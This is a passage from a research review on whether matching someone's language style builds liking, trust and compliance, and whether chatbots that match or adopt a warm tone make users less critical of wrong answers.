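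*Does It Matter What I Say?* also looked at style alone, among 49 people who chatted online about holidays in groups of three. Participants gave slightly warmer ratings to those who matched the others' function words more closely, but the correlation (0.22) was not statistically significant.

Even if style matching reliably correlates with liking, the matching may not cause the liking. People with similar backgrounds, attitudes and personalities tend to like each other and to use function words alike. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, a dissertation, tested this by comparing convergence during a conversation with the similarity of the two people's usual styles. After four-minute face-to-face conversations, both men and women were keener to contact a partner the more their styles had converged. Men were also keener on women whose usual style resembled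 their own, so prior similarity seems to matter too. In eight-minute online chats, which are closer to talking to a chatbot, the link with convergence held only for men. Attraction may also increase matching by making people pay more attention to their partner.

Randomly assigning who gets matched can rule out these explanations. *Does it pay to imitate?* (Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan, 2021) reports two experiments that did this, with hypotheses and analysis plans registered in advance. Participants took turns with an unseen partner, really a computer program, naming pictures and picking out the picture the partner had named. The key pictures each had two common names, such as "eraser" and "rubber". When a picture the participant had named came up again, the program repeated the participant's word for one group and used the other name for the second group. Participants then played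 an investment game, in which they could put up to 40 credits a turn into a shared pool, and rated the partner and the interaction from 1 to 9.

| | Partner used the participant's word | Partner used the other word |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: opinion of the partner | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| First experiment: opinion of the interaction | 6.15 | 6.27 |
| First experiment: credits shared | 25.9 | 25.5 |
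| Second experiment: opinion of the partner | 6.10 | 6.03 |
| Second experiment: opinion of the interaction | 6.75 | 6.56 |
| Second experiment: credits shared | 25.8 | 26.9 |

None of the six differences was significant, and two favoured the partner who used the other word. The partner said the same amount in both groups, which made the comparison fairer than in most studies. The contrast was also strong, because a speaker who kept to their own vocabulary would sometimes have matched the participant by chance.

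The experiments had 155 and 147 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, matching could have raised opinions of the partner in the first experiment by about 0.4 points without the researchers detecting it. Participants also sat alone naming pictures, and may hardly have felt that they were meeting anyone. The researchers tried to fix this in the second experiment by having participants first exchange personal introductions with the supposed partner, but it made no difference.

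Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Lelonkiewicz had run the same task twice in a laboratory, where participants saw their partner beforehand. Matching improved opinions of the interaction only in the first experiment and increased cooperation only in the second. The studies of grammar that Lelonkiewicz and colleagues review are no more consistent. Abrahams and colleagues found that native speakers spent longer helping someone who had copied their sentence structures, but the same laboratory had found no such effect a year earlier. In an experiment by Schoot and colleagues, copying a partner's grammar made speakers less likeable, but a second experiment with the same method found no reliable effect. These mixed results could reflect a small benefit that depends on the setting, or they could be due to chance.

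### Trust

Trust games measure how much people will risk on a partner, which may differ from how much they say they trust that partner. In *Linguistic Mimicry and Trust in Text-Based CMC*, Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) had 26 pairs of students play 28 rounds of such a game and chat by instant messenger after every five rounds. Each player had 60 tokens per round. Tokens they kept doubled in value, while tokens they invested tripled and were split evenly between the two players. Each player got 180 if both invested everything and 120 if both kept everything. But a player who kept everything while the other invested everything got 210 and left the other with 90.

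Scissors and colleagues counted a defection whenever a player invested less than they expected their partner to invest. Each extra instance of copied wording within a chat was associated with 9.6% fewer defections. Copying abbreviations such as "u" was associated with 24.4% fewer, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. But words that recurred from one chat to the next were associated with 10.3% more defections. The researchers noticed that the wording copied within a chat included more content words, such as "agree" and "invest", while the words that recurred across chats were mostly stock replies like "yeah" and "okay".

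These correlations don't show that copying builds trust. Two players who are agreeing to invest will both say "invest", so their plan could explain both the repetition and the cooperation. Scissors and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether mimicry increased trust or trust increased mimicry.

Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020), in *When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, came closer to a causal test. They had 42 pairs of students negotiate a job offer by instant messenger, with points for terms such as salary and holidays. In a third of the pairs, both people were secretly instructed to copy the other's jargon, grammar and abbreviations. In another third only one person was, and in the rest neither was. Pairs averaged 10,800 points when both copied, 9,050 when one did and 6,909 when neither did. People who copied also scored more individually than people who didn't.

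The scores may make copying look better than it was, because Muir and colleagues left out ten pairs who had not agreed on every issue. Eight of these were among the 28 pairs that included a copier, and two were among the 14 that did not, though this difference could be chance. The instructions also differed in more than copying. Muir and colleagues told copiers that good negotiators build rapport, and told everyone else to concentrate on their own plan and best outcome. They doubt that this explains the results, since nobody who recalled the copying instructions mentioned rapport as a goal.

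Participants reported more rapport with a partner who had copied them, at 16.8 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 12.3 in pairs where nobody copied. On a single question about trust, the averages were 4.0 and 2.9 out of 5. That gap is large but not statistically significant in groups this small, so the effect on trust is uncertain. None of rapport, trust or liking explained the higher scores. Matching each other's use of question words such as "how" and "why" did seem to explain the gain for pairs, probably because questions revealed what each side cared about. Matching on function words as a whole didn't predict the result.

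In *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*, Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2023) later described this study as part of the proof that rapport is responsible for the benefits of mimicry, but the study didn't find this. Similarly, Muir and colleagues cite the police study by Richardson and colleagues as linking higher style matching to more confessions, although overall matching in that study was the same with and without a confession.

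The clearest experimental link to trust comes from body language. Maddux and colleagues had pairs negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The seller's reason for selling, burnout, was private, and the seller would accept a price the buyer could afford only if the buyer also offered a job. When buyers copied the seller's mannerisms, 10 of 15 pairs reached such a deal. Muir and colleagues report that trust, but not rapport or liking, explained the benefit in that research. Trust helped both sides here, because the seller had to reveal something personal to get a good outcome. Similarly, a patient who trusts a pharmacist enough to mention every medicine they take may get safer advice.

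### Engagement without rapport

High style matching may only mean that two people are paying close attention to each other. Muir and colleagues take this view from Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002), who found little evidence that matching in online chats was associated with rapport. People can pay close attention to an opponent's argument because they want to defeat it, which would explain why style matching appears in hostile conversations as well as friendly ones. It would also explain why, in negotiations studied by Ireland and Henderson, pairs who matched more closely were less likely to reach agreement in time.

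Niederhoffer and Pennebaker also examined President Nixon's recorded conversations with his aides during the Watergate scandal. As Richardson and colleagues recount, the aides generally matched Nixon's style, except in John Dean's last conversation with him, when Dean had become convinced that the others were setting him up to take the blame. Dean presumably still had good reason to listen, so attention alone doesn't explain why he stopped matching. A loss of loyalty or deference may explain it better, although one conversation isn't enough to establish that.

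Newer evidence also links matching to rapport. Richardson and Nash (2021), in *‘Rapport myopia’ in investigative interviews*, studied 133 mock police interviews by trainee officers. The people playing the suspects reported more rapport when their style was closer to the interviewer's, and so did a retired detective who watched by video. The interviewers' ratings showed no such link, perhaps because they were too busy running the interview to notice. The mock suspects were actors or university staff with nothing to lose, so the rapport they reported might not mean that a real suspect would trust the interviewer.

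### Compliance

The best-known evidence that copying someone's words affects what they do comes from restaurants. In *Mimicry for money* (Van Baaren, 2003), a waitress repeated some customers' orders word for word. To the others, she might say something cheerful such as "Coming right up!" Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003) reports that repeating the order nearly doubled the average tip, to almost 3 guilders, or about $1.20. In a second experiment, tips with copying were also higher than the average before the study began, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because failing to repeat orders lowered tips.

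Lelonkiewicz and colleagues object that nobody reported checking whether the waitress behaved the same way with both groups. She may have said less to customers whose orders she didn't repeat and seemed impolite to them. Another study by van Baaren addresses part of this objection. The servers let customers know they had taken the order, either by paraphrasing it or by writing it down in front of them, and repeating it exactly still brought larger tips. Paraphrasing is a particularly good comparison because it shows that the server understood the order. But a server who knows which customers she is copying could still smile at them more.

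Copying may also affect much bigger decisions, such as whether to hire a lawyer. *Mimicry and law* (Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a lawyer copied some new clients but not others during their first half-hour meeting. She repeated and paraphrased what they said and adopted their tone of voice. In the pooled comparisons of copying speech with not copying it, clients she copied had 3.5 times the odds of giving her power of attorney, which is authority to act in their case.

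If 40% of clients would have hired the lawyer anyway, multiplying their odds by 3.5 raises that share to about 70%, because odds are not the same as percentages. Each group had only 30 clients, so the margin of error is wide. With the same starting point, the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. In the second experiment, the difference between copying speech and not copying was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

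A more serious problem is that the lawyer spent half an hour answering the clients she didn't mimic with remarks like "okay". Kulesza and colleagues conclude that mimicry alone made the difference, but a client could reasonably prefer a lawyer who showed that she had understood the case. Several studies make a similar comparison.

| Setting | Copying | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law office | Repeats and paraphrases the client's account | "Okay" | Clients hired the lawyer more often |
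| Electronics shop | "Of course I can help you buy an MP3 player" | "Of course" | Customers spent more |
| Complaints desk | Repeats the whole complaint about a broken television | "Yes", "clear", "done" | Customers rated the clerk 6.4 out of 7, against 5.6 |
| Restaurant | Repeats the order | Paraphrases it or writes it down | Customers tipped more |
| Picture naming | "Eraser" | "Rubber" | No difference in liking or cooperation |

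The first three comparisons don't separate the effect of copying from the effects of saying more and showing understanding. An AI assistant that kept its own style would hardly ever answer a medical question with "okay", so we can learn little from these results about what would happen if it stopped matching users' style. The last two comparisons are more relevant, but their results conflict. Copying may have worked in the restaurant because customers met their waitress in person and could hear her tone of voice.

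It is also unclear whether a larger tip shows trust. Kulesza and colleagues cite studies in which people who had been copied also gave more to others, including charities and people who had never copied them. If copying makes people more generous, they could tip a waitress more without trusting her recommendations more. Hiring a lawyer is better evidence of trust, but the study didn't record whether clients who signed had compared her with other lawyers or questioned her advice.

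### Scrutiny

*You Want to Know the Truth?* (Stel, van Dijk and Olivier, 2009) reports the most direct experiment on judging whether someone is telling the truth. One person either lied or told the truth while an observer either copied their facial expressions and movements or didn't. The observers who copied were less accurate at judging both whether the speaker was telling the truth and what the speaker really felt.

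However, it was the person doing the copying who became a worse judge. An assistant that matches a user is in that person's position, so the nearest parallel would be an assistant that became worse at spotting a dishonest user. The finding would apply to users only if they copied the assistant, as people sometimes do with a computer's words. Even then, the explanation might not apply to text. Van Leusen (2012) explains in *Leugendetectie*, a thesis that builds on the experiment, that copying leaves the questioner more exposed to a liar's misleading nonverbal signals, but a text conversation has no facial expressions to copy.

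Matching is not a dependable sign of honesty either. Yirka (2021), in *Liars found to coordinate body movements with the person they are lying*, reports experiments in which students tended to copy the movements of the person they were lying to. Language may work the other way. Richardson and colleagues cite a study in which insiders trying to steal information matched their co-workers' language far less than honest colleagues did, and the gap grew over time.

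Police interrogations are a harder test because suspects have strong reasons to dispute what the interrogator says. Richardson and colleagues analysed 64 interrogations by a Canadian police force, 25 of which contained a confession. They removed everything after the confession so that relief or resignation couldn't affect the result. The average style-matching score was 0.85 in interrogations with a confession and 0.86 in those without one.

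Before a confession, suspects increasingly matched the interrogator's function words. When suspects did not confess, the interrogator's matching of the suspect rose slightly, but not significantly. Taylor and Thomas found a similar pattern in hostage negotiations. In successful negotiations, the hostage taker tended to match the police negotiator, while in unsuccessful ones neither side clearly followed the other.

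In both settings, the people who gave way were the ones who converged. The argument for a limit relies on a different prediction, that people give way when someone else converges towards them. These studies don't support that prediction, but they don't refute it either, since police officers seldom set out to match a suspect's style. They do suggest watching for users who begin to write like their assistant.

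A confession also doesn't necessarily show a failure of scrutiny. A guilty suspect may confess because the evidence is overwhelming, or may decide to confess and then become more cooperative while waiting for the chance. The researchers didn't know which confessions were true. They suggest that vulnerable adults might be especially likely to match an interrogator, and that this might help explain false confessions, but they couldn't test either idea with these transcripts.

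Market research comes closer to the situation of a user whose style an assistant matches. In studies that Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues review, an interviewer copied some people's speech and gestures while asking their opinion of a soft drink. Those people rated the drink more highly than people the interviewer hadn't copied, even when they knew the interviewer had a personal interest in the research. Another team found that copying also improved opinions of a drink that tasted bad.

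If the result holds up, copying can bias a judgement even when people have been warned about the other person's interests and have tasted the drink themselves. That would be worrying for anyone relying on disclosure to protect users. But people may also have felt awkward criticising the drink in front of somebody pleasant. The studies measured what they told the interviewer, not whether they would have bought the drink afterwards or noticed a false claim on the label. The interviewer also copied gestures, so the effect may not have come from copying words.

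### Why similarity might affect trust

People process familiar language easily, and they may like a speaker partly for that reason. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* applies this idea to typical styles, which resemble the way most people talk. People might also find an easy sentence more believable and so check it less. But easier reading leaves more attention for the content, so a reader might catch more errors. If typical language is enough to produce the effect, limiting how closely an assistant matches a user's style would not remove that source of trust.

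Perceived similarity works differently, because a listener who hears their own way of talking may assume that the speaker shares their background and values, and so wishes them well. This predicts that the listener will worry less about the speaker's motives. It gives them a weaker reason to stop checking facts, since a well-meaning friend can still give wrong advice about ibuprofen. The assumption would do most harm where motives matter, such as when a chatbot recommends a product sold by the chatbot's maker.

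A shared style can also suggest that a speaker belongs to the listener's group, and people may accept claims from a fellow member that they would question from an outsider. If the group already distrusts official sources, its members could check such claims much less. But this only happens if the speaker passes for a member, and a clumsy imitation may make people more suspicious.

A fourth explanation is that people feel heard. Van Baaren says that mimicry creates a sense of "we-ness" and makes people more generous. Someone who feels this way might think it rude to ask for proof, but might equally feel comfortable enough to ask a question that would otherwise embarrass them. The negotiations Muir and colleagues studied fit the second possibility better, because the matching that helped was in the words people used to ask for information.

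These mechanisms could operate together, and they don't all predict less checking, so an experiment that measured only trust couldn't tell them apart.

### How well each link holds

Copying someone's words probably increases rapport in some face-to-face settings, and perhaps in some written ones. The evidence that it makes people like the speaker is weaker, because the best-controlled experiments found no effect and earlier ones contradict each other. In text, people's existing similarities and shared task can explain much of the apparent link between copying and trust. The evidence for an effect on compliance is better, mainly because a server who repeated an order earned more in tips than one who paraphrased it. But tips are a poor guide to whether someone would accept medical advice.

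This research offers almost no evidence that trust leads people to check less. None of these experiments varied how closely a speaker matched a listener's language and then counted the errors the listener caught. The lie-detection experiment tested the person who did the copying, and the interrogation study couldn't separate persuasion from guilt.

Studies of this size may be too small to detect an effect of matching on checking, so finding no effect would not show that there is none. As an invented example, suppose matching raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of trust reduces checking by 0.3 standard deviations. If matching affects checking only through trust, it reduces checking by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The larger of the two experiments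 by Lelonkiewicz and colleagues had 155 people in total.

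## Whether people respond the same way to a machine

Researchers who study matching with chatbots could in principle avoid one weakness of the restaurant and law-office experiments by changing a program's wording without changing the rest of its manner. In practice, telling a chatbot to match its users tends to change something else too, such as how steady its tone is or how well it argues.

There is some reason to expect people to react to a machine that matches their writing as they would to a person who does. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026) describes research from the 1990s by Nass and colleagues, in which participants said that the rules of politeness don't apply to computers but followed them anyway. Nass and Lee later found that people preferred a computer whose voice suited their own personality. But someone can be polite to a machine, or enjoy its voice, without believing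 what it tells them.

### Early voice assistants

*Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019), a study at Apple, tested a voice assistant that an experimenter operated from behind a screen. The experimenter scored each request from 1 to 5 for chattiness and played a reply with the same score. A terse question about the weather got "74 and clear", while a very chatty one got a reply that began "Well, my sources are telling me" and went on to discuss jackets. The 20 participants' average trust rating rose from 4.0 before the session to 4.46 afterwards.

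The rise in ratings is weak evidence for matching a user's style. Participants gave the first rating before they had used the assistant, and all of them tried a chatty version and a terse version before the matching one. The study had no comparison group, so people may simply have come to like an assistant that worked well because a person was running it.

Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, included a comparison group. Thirty people each talked for about 18 minutes to a fully automatic voice agent, which matched half of them on pronoun use, repetition, length, speed, pitch and loudness. To match wording, the program chose whichever of its ten best candidate replies was closest to the user's style. The candidates usually meant much the same thing, so this method changed the style while largely preserving the content.

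Participants did not trust the matching agent significantly more (p = .22; the usual threshold is below .05). The paper's abstract instead emphasises people with a "high consideration" style, who tend to pause more and give the other speaker room. They rated the matching agent 4.56 for trustworthiness and the other agent 3.6. But only 14 participants had this style, five of whom used the agent that didn't match, and their response to matching did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

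Hoegen and colleagues also noticed that matching can backfire. If an agent gives a poor answer, the user may start to sound frustrated, and matching that frustration will probably make the conversation worse.

### A companion that changed its tone every turn

*The Adaptation Paradox*, by James Brandt and Cecilia Wang, is a much larger test, with hypotheses and an analysis plan registered in advance. Brandt and Wang had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. For half of the participants, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, its instructions changed during the conversation.

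1. Before each reply, a program counted function words in the user's last five messages.
2. It turned the counts into an instruction in ordinary English, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone.
3. It added this to the chatbot's standing instructions, and the chatbot wrote its reply.

Participants didn't know which version they had. The adaptive version scored lower on satisfaction, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35), although Brandt and Wang had expected participants to prefer it. It also felt less personal and less human-like to them. It even scored lower on adapting to the way they talked, with 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for the version with the fixed instruction (d = 0.48).

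The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Brandt and Wang don't give the average trust scores, but their test statistic implies a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, presumably in favour of the fixed style, as with the other ratings. They measured trust with statements such as "The chatbot seemed honest". The chats were open-ended and gave participants no particular claim to check, so the experiment didn't test how carefully people scrutinise what a chatbot tells them.

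The evidence against the adaptive version is also less solid than it looks. Brandt and Wang tested seven main outcomes and found three significant differences between the styles, none of which would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The rating of adaptiveness is stronger evidence (p = .003), but people who enjoy a conversation may rate the chatbot highly on everything, including how well it adapts to them.

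A bigger problem is that the adaptive chatbot matched its users no more closely, on average, than the fixed version did. Brandt and Wang scored every turn for language style matching, and found that it declined during conversations with the fixed version and held up better with the adaptive one. The fixed version also matched its users to some extent. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found that ChatGPT converged strongly towards users in ordinary conversations, without any special instruction.

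The experiment therefore mostly compared a steady tone with one that a program could revise at every turn. Brandt and Wang suspect that the revisions made the chatbot seem incoherent, though they present this as a hypothesis for later experiments. Their suspicion is plausible, since a companion who is formal in one message and chummy in the next is hard to get to know. Their survey asked whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style, but they don't report the answers, which would have helped to test the idea. The extra instruction may also have made a small model write worse replies.

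A different control group could separate the effect of matching from the effect of an unstable tone. Each participant would talk to a chatbot that matched another participant's style, so its tone would shift just as often but wouldn't follow their own. If people disliked this chatbot and the matching one equally, the shifting would be the cause. If they disliked only this one, they would be responding to whether the style matched theirs.

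Brandt and Wang recommend that designers limit the size of style shifts, or spread them over several turns, and filter out passing quirks such as typos and unusual slang. They want these limits to make adaptation feel natural, while critics of matching want similar limits for the opposite purpose. People might trust a chatbot that matched them smoothly more than the one Brandt and Wang tested. They may also trust a steady voice, since Gulati and Oliver think consistency helps make people trust chatbots. A company that adopted a house style to make users more sceptical could therefore lead them to trust the assistant more.

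The experiment offers only indirect support for letting users choose the style, because no participant could choose how the chatbot wrote. The paper's advice to favour user-directed personalisation comes from a separate part of the design, in which some participants described an animal and got a picture of it to represent the chatbot. They reported more rapport than people who picked a ready-made picture (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), but not significantly more than people who had no picture.

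### Debating a chatbot that copies you

McMahon's study, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, measured whether people changed their minds as well as how much they trusted the chatbot. Twenty people each had six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on claims such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". Before each debate, they rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 and wrote at least 30 words defending their view. They then argued with the chatbot, which took the other side, and rated the claim again. The chatbot copied their words and style in three of the debates and avoided them in the other three.

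| Average | Matching chatbot | Diverging chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion change towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) | 5.7 | 7.2 | .970 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.08 | 2.79 | .218 |
| "I was persuaded by the system" (1 to 5) | 2.84 | 2.53 | .465 |
| "I understood the system's arguments" (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.16 | .028 |
| "The conversations were mentally demanding" (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.74 | .032 |

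The diverging chatbot changed opinions slightly more, while participants trusted the matching one slightly more and felt more persuaded by it. None of these differences was statistically significant. A study of this size could reliably detect only a large effect, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

Reactions to the diverging chatbot also varied more. On average, five participants moved further from its position, compared with one for the matching chatbot, while others moved a long way towards it. McMahon calls this polarising, but found no explanation in people's experience of AI, attitudes to it, gender or first language. Irritation may be part of the explanation. One participant, who typed in capitals to the diverging chatbot but not to the matching one, told it, "I'm not even reading the rest of your argument".

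The two chatbots also differed in persona. Early versions of the diverging one sounded unnatural, so McMahon let it adopt the persona of an analyst or a policy adviser, whichever was further from the participant's style. Both personas were formal, and one focused on evidence while the other focused on effects on society. The matching chatbot had no persona. People may have found the diverging chatbot convincing because it sounded like an expert.

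The matching chatbot had to argue using its opponent's own words. One participant said that it "just repeated the same structure and arguments". When another protested that they had already agreed with it, its answer began, "I see that you agreed with me, but". Such crude copying could easily weaken an argument, whereas subtler matching might not.

Measurements of the transcripts confirm that the chatbots differed mainly in repetition. McMahon instructed them to reach style-matching scores of 0.80 and 0.25, but they scored 0.58 and 0.52. Word overlap, relative to the length of the user's text, was about twice as high for the matching chatbot. The participants were mostly fellow students and peers. Of the 17 who gave their background, seven studied or worked in computing or AI and 11 were not native speakers of English.

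The study provides little evidence about a house style, because neither chatbot wrote the same way to everyone. If people do find arguments harder to follow from a diverging chatbot, it might be because diverging makes them harder or because matching makes them easier. The second explanation fits the trial of the film chatbot Konrad, whose users reported less effort when it adopted their terms. But McMahon asked ten such questions without correcting for the number of tests, so the differences in understanding and mental demand could be due to chance.

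One of McMahon's side results bears on the argument that trust makes people less critical. Among participants who debated the matching chatbot, those who trusted it more changed their minds less (a correlation of −0.52). McMahon suggests that they saw it as an honest but weak opponent. That would fit the trust questionnaire, which includes a question about whether the system is deceptive. With the diverging chatbot, trust and opinion change were unrelated. The pattern could easily disappear in a larger sample, but it suggests that a high trust score need not mean that people are giving in. The debates also had no right answers, so participants who changed their minds may have been careless or heard a good argument.

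McMahon also mentions a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues of a negotiation chatbot that matched people's vocabulary. It found no significant effect on satisfaction or perceived trustworthiness.

### A chatty manner and false health claims

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, measured whether people believed false information. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each submitted a question from a list and got an answer containing misinformation, delivered in either a more or a less conversational manner. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

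People who got the more conversational answers trusted them more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty manner seems to weaken this assumption, removing one reason for doubt.

This is evidence about tone rather than matching. The conversational version was equally conversational with everyone, and because participants took their questions from a list, they gave the assistant little style to match. A limit on matching would leave such a tone in place, and a house style would help only if the company chose a fairly dry one.

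The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check answers. Some participants saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to press a button that checked the answer for supporting evidence, some could choose whether to press it, and some had neither. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. People who chose to press it may have been more doubtful to begin with, but this can't explain a drop among people who had to press it.

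Since every answer contained misinformation, the experiment can't show whether the tool helped people tell good answers from bad ones or just made them warier. A fall in trust also may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in a chatbot's answers about research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the language model less when using the interface (d = 0.44), but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly.

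### Counting the wrong answers people accept

Of the experiments, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to measuring scrutiny. It asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

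Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. Yazan and colleagues wrote the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rephrase them, so that the facts stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. As in Liao and Sundar's experiment, the tone did not depend on how the user wrote.

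| What participants did | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 times | .030 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 times | .057 |
| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 times | .347 |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.6 times | .502 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 times | .751 |

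If a person has a 40% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the first row implies a chance of about 58% with the warm one. The margin of error runs from about 42% to 72%, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

People agreed with more wrong answers without getting significantly fewer questions right. This is possible because each question had one correct option and three wrong ones. Someone who would have wrongly picked Peru might pick Venezuela, also wrong, because a cheerful chatbot suggested it. Warmth may also have led some people to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, but too few for the experiment to detect.

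Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant. But the estimate for right answers is almost as large, and the two results differ mainly in which side of the .05 threshold they fall on. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat likelier to go along with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and this one was wrong half the time. If an assistant is right 19 times out of 20, the same push towards agreement could lead people to accept more good answers than bad ones, although one bad answer about medicines could outweigh many good ones about plants.

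The experiment found no clear effect of warmth on checking, but the estimates are very uncertain. The true odds of opening an ordinary website with the warm chatbot could be anywhere from a tenth to three times the odds with the neutral one. Most people had a fixed habit, with 82 looking at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never looking at them. A manner that changes how people weigh an answer may do little to change a habit like this, at least within a single session.

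People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open outside sources. They also did worse when the chatbot was wrong and better when it was right. The case for a limit depends on this link between trust and checking. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking may also have lowered trust, since someone who had looked things up and caught the chatbot in a mistake would have had good reason to report less trust.

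Visits to ordinary websites had no detectable link with accuracy either, possibly because participants had already seen the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that seemed to confirm it. Counting only the pages people opened could therefore make a hurried search look like a careful one. People who tended to consult other AI sources, however, were more accurate.

The same set-up could test matching if one chatbot adapted to each participant's writing and another kept a steady style, with the same facts in both. If matching had half the effect that warmth had on accepting wrong answers, researchers would need more people than in the original experiment, about 1,300 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, judging by that experiment's margin of error. They would also have to get participants to write enough for the chatbot to match, since many people in the original experiment never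 sent a chatbot a message.

### How often users question an answer

Outside experiments, people can ask a chatbot for its source or tell it that it is wrong. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such replies in English-language conversations from two large public collections, using a language model to label them. Of 368,644 replies to answers that users could reasonably have checked, 28.7% questioned or disputed the answer. That figure understates how much people check, because it leaves out those who looked up the answer elsewhere without saying so.

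Biswas and Lin examined 11 features of the chatbots' answers, including links, expressions of doubt and refusals, but not how closely an answer resembled the user's writing. That measure would be fairly easy to add, because *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* measured convergence in WildChat, one of Biswas and Lin's two collections. A researcher could add a score for resemblance to each answer and see whether users question the closely matched ones less often.

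A study would have to compare answers that match the same user's writing to different degrees. Otherwise the study might only show that people who write in a certain way are easier to match and also less inclined to argue. Even with the same user, an answer might be questioned less because it was clearer, so the researcher would also need to know which answers were wrong.

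## Whether trained assistants converge more than people do

People who argue for a limit assume that assistants match their users more closely than people match each other. Researchers have found that assistants tend to repeat a user's nouns and names more than a person would. For function words the answer depends on the comparison, and assistants barely match some dialects at all. Researchers also don't know whether training on human feedback causes the matching, because the few relevant tests mostly cover dialect and tone.

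### ChatGPT and its users

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, by Terra Blevins, measures convergence in real conversations from WildChat, a research project that gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to record their chats. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and calculated coordination scores for both sides. Blevins did the same for two English collections of human conversation, one of practice dialogues about everyday life and one of chats in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

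| Who is replying | Function words (average) | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

When a user's message contained a common noun such as "code" or "market", ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain the same noun. For people giving help with Ubuntu, the increase was 10 points. The Ubuntu helpers converged no more than the people they helped, so the role of answering questions alone doesn't seem to explain ChatGPT's score.

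The tasks might explain some of the gap in nouns. When a user asks ChatGPT to improve a paragraph about the housing market, the reply has to mention the housing market. People seldom make such requests in chats about Ubuntu. ChatGPT's replies are also far longer than the human ones, and longer replies are more likely to use most of the obvious nouns for their topic. Some of the gap is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the logs.

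The gap in function words is less certain. Without negations, ChatGPT's average falls from 0.068 to about 0.050, compared with 0.041 for the everyday dialogues. People in those dialogues converged slightly more than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. The score for negations may also depend heavily on the length of the messages and replies.

ChatGPT converged more than its users did on all nine classes of function words. But users are an imperfect stand-in for a human assistant because they mostly give instructions. They may also write differently because they know they are talking to a machine. *Stylistic Shifts in Human–LLM Conversations* found that customers' grammar, politeness and range of vocabulary differed depending on whether they were writing to a chatbot or a human representative.

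In each of the eight languages, ChatGPT's average for function words was about two to three times its users' average. ChatGPT's average ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. The Italian word list covered only five classes, so a high score for one of them, quantifiers (0.337), raised the average considerably. English was near the middle of the range, so the matching doesn't seem to depend on how much text in a language the model has seen. Blevins had no human conversations in the other seven languages, so the study couldn't check whether ChatGPT converges more than people do in those languages.

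### Why another score gives the opposite answer

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, also used WildChat but concluded that language models match their users less than people match each other. Language style matching (LSM) scores averaged 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across about 29,000 English conversations. In a second collection of logs, averages ranged from 0.63 for an early Llama model to 0.72 for Claude 2. The developers of the word-counting software they used give 0.83 to 0.94 as the usual range for human conversation.

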